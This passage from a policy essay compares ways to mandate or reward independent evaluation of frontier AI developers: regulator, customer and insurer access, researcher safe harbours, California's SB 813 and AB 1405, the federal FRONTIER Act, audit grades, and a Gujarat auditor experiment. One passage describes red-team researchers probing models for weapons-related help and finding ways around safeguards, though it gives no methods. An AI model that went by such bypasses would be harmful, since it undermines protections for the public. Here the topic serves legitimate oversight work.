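The first and last of these arguments are stronger against fixed tests than against requirements in general. Anthropic's June proposal would require developers to engage an independent evaluator regularly but would leave much of the method to the evaluator. The evaluator would have access to the most capable models and would publish a review of the developer's own risk report. A requirement like this can stay current as long as evaluators keep up with new methods.

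The shortage of evaluators is harder to solve. A requirement would create steady demand and could lead more people to train as evaluators, as California's green building rules did for their field. But European audit mandates also brought in many small firms with less experienced auditors. Much depends on whether enough people can learn to evaluate frontier models before the most dangerous models arrive. If training them takes many years, an early requirement for everyone will mostly produce shallow evaluations.

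### Who could hold the option

The choice of holder affects which dangers an evaluation is likely to cover. The table compares four possibilities.

| Holder | What the holder wants to know | What triggers the right | Who pays | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Whether a model endangers the public | An incident, a warning, a major new model or a random draw | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | Unreleased models, internal records and staff |
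| Large customer | Whether a model is safe and reliable in the customer's own business | A purchase, a renewal or a failure | The customer | A test version of the model and records of relevant faults |
| Insurer | How likely claims are and how large they could be | An application, a renewal or a claim | The insured companies, through their premiums | Records of incidents, security and safeguards |
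| Independent researcher | Whatever the researcher suspects | A research question | Research funders | The public product, or more with special approval |

A developer could hinder a regulator by handing over documents slowly, disputing requests in court, or fixing the most visible problems before the evaluators arrive. Large daily fines would discourage delay, and a duty to preserve records would make last-minute fixes easier to detect. A regulator also needs enough specialists to make the threat of an evaluation credible. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) states that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation was appropriated $15 million, and that a draft federal law would have authorised $100 million a year.

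A large customer can ask for a contractual right to evaluate the model, but the developer can refuse to sell on those terms or offer a standard certificate instead. If computing capacity is scarce, customers may compete for it by giving up the right. Legislators could ban such waivers, as Massachusetts has done for home inspections. Even then, a bank would mainly test whether the model leaks its clients' data or gives them bad advice, and would have little reason to pay for tests of whether the model helps other people make weapons.

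Insurers have a broader interest in harm to third parties, but only up to the limit of the policy. If a policy pays at most $500 million, the insurer loses no more in a $100 billion disaster than in a $1 billion one, so it has little reason to distinguish between them. A developer that dislikes an insurer's questions can go without cover or find an insurer that asks fewer. A law requiring liability insurance would rule out only the first option.

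The regulator is the best holder of the option to evaluate for catastrophic risks, because its job is to consider everyone who might be harmed. Other holders could still catch faults that a regulator would miss or consider too small to pursue. But each holder with access to internal models is another possible source of leaks, so it makes sense to give only the regulator the deepest access and let the others work mainly with released products.

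### Protecting researchers from developers

Independent researchers can already test public AI models, but a developer may close their accounts or threaten to sue them for breaking its terms of use. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers commit to a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research in the public interest from legal action if the researcher follows established practice for disclosing security flaws. The technical safe harbour would protect the researcher's account from termination.

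A researcher who wants to know whether a model will help someone attack a water system has to send the kind of requests that the developer's software is designed to detect and block. If the software closes the researcher's account halfway through the study, a technical safe harbour would require the developer to restore the account. If the researcher finds a way around the model's safeguards, reports it privately and publishes after giving the developer time to fix it, a legal safe harbour would prevent the developer from suing over the tests.

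The developer might still argue that the researcher acted in bad faith by publishing too soon or testing more than was necessary. Longpre and colleagues therefore insist that the company should not be the sole judge of good faith, as it was under Meta's and Anthropic's definitions at the time. A court could decide instead, but few researchers can afford a long case. A university or an independent panel could approve researchers in advance and hear appeals quickly.

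Developers can fairly object that a criminal could also claim to be doing research. Advance approval would deal with most such cases, but it would also exclude amateurs and slow everyone else down. Early applicants under Article 40 had trouble just proving that they qualified.

The proposed safe harbours are voluntary promises by companies. If legislators made them binding, they would become a mandated option. This would be cheap, and it would give developers no official minimum to settle for, because protecting researchers does not excuse a developer from anything else. But it would not let researchers see models that a developer uses only internally, or how the developer trains and monitors its models. Binding safe harbours would therefore complement embedded evaluators but could not replace them.

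### Voluntary verification in California

A law can also leave evaluation voluntary but reward developers that choose it. California considered a strong form of this in SB 813. An early version of the bill might have given developers a legal presumption in their favour if a certified model later caused harm, according to LegiPlex's summary, *California Senate Bill SB813*.

Such a reward could attract many developers, but it also gives them a reason to seek the certificate that is easiest to get. Suppose a developer expects to pay $50 million in damages over a model's life, and certification would reduce that to $10 million. The developer would pay up to $40 million for the certificate, however shallow the evaluation behind it. If a strict evaluator fails 30% of models and a lenient one fails 5%, the developer would choose the lenient one unless it charged much more. The state would have to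 keep lenient evaluators out, because the reward itself would not.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker version on 9 September 2026. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The company they assess may pay them, but the fee may not depend on the result. Developers do not have to hire one, and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary.

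The final law does not shield developers from lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is a better incentive than a presumption, because a court can give more weight to a deep audit than to a shallow one. The incentive may be weak, though, since a developer cannot know in advance how much an audit will help.

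An audit could hurt a developer in court. If the auditor found a serious fault and the developer ignored it, anyone the model injured as a result would presumably use the report as evidence. A developer with doubts about its model may therefore prefer not to commission an audit, and a requirement would remove that choice.

Newsom signed a second law, AB 1405, on the same day. It requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars anyone not on it from doing "covered" audits from then on, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Covered audits are those that assess the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A voluntary test of whether a model can help make a weapon probably falls outside this definition, so the register should not stop unregistered specialists from doing deeper evaluations.

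OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, arguing that California would create its own auditing standards while national and international ones were still developing. Its members would have to meet any extra standards, but the concern about conflicting rules is reasonable. SB 813 partly addresses it by requiring the agency to accept work done for similar requirements elsewhere where practicable. One thorough audit could then meet several sets of requirements, and the developer could spend the money it saved on testing.

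### Federal verification organisations

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make verification compulsory for the largest developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to two committees that day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action since.

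The bill has two levels of scrutiny. A developer that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development would need a yearly audit of whether it followed its own safety framework, much as in Illinois. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether its safety measures were good enough.

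The verifier would assess both released models and those the developer uses internally. It could see unredacted records and interview staff. At least every six months, it would report to the developer and the Department of Commerce at the same time. If it found an immediate risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's use. A developer that broke these rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

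This sets a much higher minimum standard than the Illinois audit, under which a developer can do well by keeping weak promises. But the verifier would have to make a difficult judgement. The bill defines acceptable safety as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $2 billion a year and could cause a $500 billion disaster. If the yearly chance of disaster is one in 1,000, the expected loss is $500 million a year and the model passes. If the chance is one in 100, the expected loss is $5 billion and it fails. Nobody can currently measure such a probability well enough to tell the two cases apart, so verifiers would have a lot of room to reach the answer their client wants.

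The developer would choose its verifier from licensed organisations. To limit the pressure this puts on verifiers, the department would have to check that each organisation was independent of the AI industry, and would revoke its licence if that changed. A strict test could leave very few candidates, since even METR and Apollo Research have ties to AI companies.

The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct that leads to death or serious injury. This would reduce one pressure that led American auditors in the 1930s and Scottish surveyors to give narrower or vaguer opinions. It would also remove a reason to be careful, and the main remaining one would be the threat of losing their licence. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless the verifier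 had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. Verifiers might therefore protect themselves by listing every weakness they can think of, which would make the important ones harder to notice.

Some parts of the bill address the arguments for an option to evaluate. The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. Developers would face regular evaluations, and the department could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check a verifier's findings or to investigate an incident.

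Trahan's office argues that private verifiers are "inherently more agile" than a federal regulator. They can probably hire specialists and adopt new methods more quickly. But the department would still need its own experts to recognise an obsolete method or a lenient verifier.

The sponsors seem to have taken the shortage of verifiers seriously. An earlier draft, summarised in the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*, required a verifier for every frontier developer with revenue above $500 million. The July bill covers fewer companies, and none of them would need a verifier until a year after the department had licensed one that could take on a client. It also calls for a yearly report on how many verifiers exist and whether they can meet demand. But a single available verifier could trigger the requirement for every developer above the threshold.

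The sponsors also want a single national standard to prevent "a patchwork of state regulations", according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). If Congress kept the national standard but weakened the verification rules to pass the bill, developers could face weaker minimum requirements than those in Illinois.

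### Grades above the minimum

A single pass mark gives a developer no official credit for doing more. The June 2026 version of SB 813 offered a way to give that credit through a state commission, which would have published a minimum standard based on the law and an "advanced safety standard" for systems that went well beyond it. The final version has neither the commission nor the two standards.

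Making audits compulsory removes the signal a developer sends by choosing to be audited. Published grades for an audit's depth, such as the four assurance levels Brundage and colleagues propose, could restore it. A developer required to reach level one could show customers and investors that it had paid for level two.

However, grades for depth could easily mislead people. A level two audit may find serious problems, while a level one audit of another developer finds none because the auditor could see so little. Someone who thought the higher level meant greater safety would trust the wrong company. The grade should therefore always appear with the auditor's main findings.

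Developers can also bunch just above the threshold for each grade, as LEED buildings do. This matters less if the steps are close together, because a developer that can gain credit for one more month of access, or for letting auditors see one more internal model, has a reason to do more. Since there are only a handful of developers, a regulator could publish those details for each company. Specialists would learn more from them than from a grade, although most customers would probably still look only at the grade.

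### A board to keep the standards current

Manheim and colleagues argue that fixed auditing standards for AI do harm because they multiply, contradict each other and soon go out of date. They propose a permanent board to develop and revise auditing methods, as similar bodies do in financial accounting. They also want audits to cover how a company collects data, trains its models and treats safety concerns, as well as the finished model.

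A board could revise standards faster than a legislature, but perhaps not fast enough. Within weeks, AutoGPT changed what people could do with existing models. A board that consulted all the affected groups and then voted would probably have taken months to respond.

The board would do better to set rules on matters that change slowly, such as how much evaluators may see, which conflicts of interest disqualify them and what they must publish. These rules would have been as useful in 2023 as they are now, and they address the main ways a developer can weaken an evaluation. The board could let evaluators choose the tests and ask them to justify their choice.

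It would be hard to find independent board members in such a small field, because most people who understand frontier models well have worked for a developer or for an evaluator that depends on one. Manheim and colleagues themselves warn that industries can capture the bodies that set their standards. SB 813 requires working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Competitors may stop each other from skewing the rules in their own favor, but they all benefit from an easy audit.

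### Random assignment in Gujarat

Most of these designs still let developers choose their evaluators. An experiment in Gujarat, India, tested what happens when companies lose that choice. The state requires certain polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit, and the factories had always hired and paid the auditors themselves.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year study of 473 factories, run with the state's environmental regulator. About half the factories kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate team remeasured some of the chimneys and waste pipes soon after the auditor's visit. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

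Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the difference came largely from incentives rather than from which firms took part.

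The factories under the new system also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. This is unusually strong evidence that better auditing can change what companies do, because the researchers assigned factories to the new system at random. But they introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. It also compared two kinds of compulsory audit, so it does not show whether either displaced voluntary ones.

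### Adapting the scheme to a few developers

The central fund should work for frontier AI regardless of how many developers there are. If five developers paid into a fund and a regulator hired the evaluators, no developer could punish a critical evaluator by withholding payment. The evaluators would depend on the regulator instead, so the regulator's independence would matter more. Developers would also have to lose the power to refuse an evaluator or remove one early, since access can matter more to an evaluator than money.

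Random assignment would be harder to copy. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors, who could learn most of what they needed in a short visit. A team inside an AI company needs months to understand the company's systems, and that knowledge is lost if the team moves every year. Each move would also bring a rival's secrets into the next company. Assignments of two or three years would reduce both problems. Even if there were only three qualified teams and one had a conflict of interest, a random draw between the other two would still stop the developer from picking the friendlier one.

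Rechecking would need the most adaptation. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney and compare the numbers, but many conclusions about AI risk are judgements on which two careful evaluators may honestly disagree. A second team of AI evaluators could at least repeat some of the first team's tests. A regulator could also give evaluators a model with a planted fault and see who finds it. Paying evaluators more for accuracy would make sense in such an exercise, where the right answer is known, but not for an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe.

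A requirement and an option could share the same few evaluators. In the earlier example of 12 specialists and six developers, a law could place one specialist permanently at each developer and keep the other six as a team. A specialist working alone could notice a weakened safeguard or an unexplained incident and ask the regulator to send the team, but could not evaluate a whole company. If each visit lasted six months, the team could examine two developers a year. That is half as many as two teams of six could examine, but the regulator would have much better information about where to send the team.

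Such a scheme could still reduce scrutiny at the most open companies. METR's six researchers at Anthropic would make up half the specialists in this example, and the law might move five of them elsewhere. Legislators could avoid this by letting a developer count an existing evaluation towards the requirement, provided the evaluators had enough access and freedom to publish, and the developer gave up its power to remove them.
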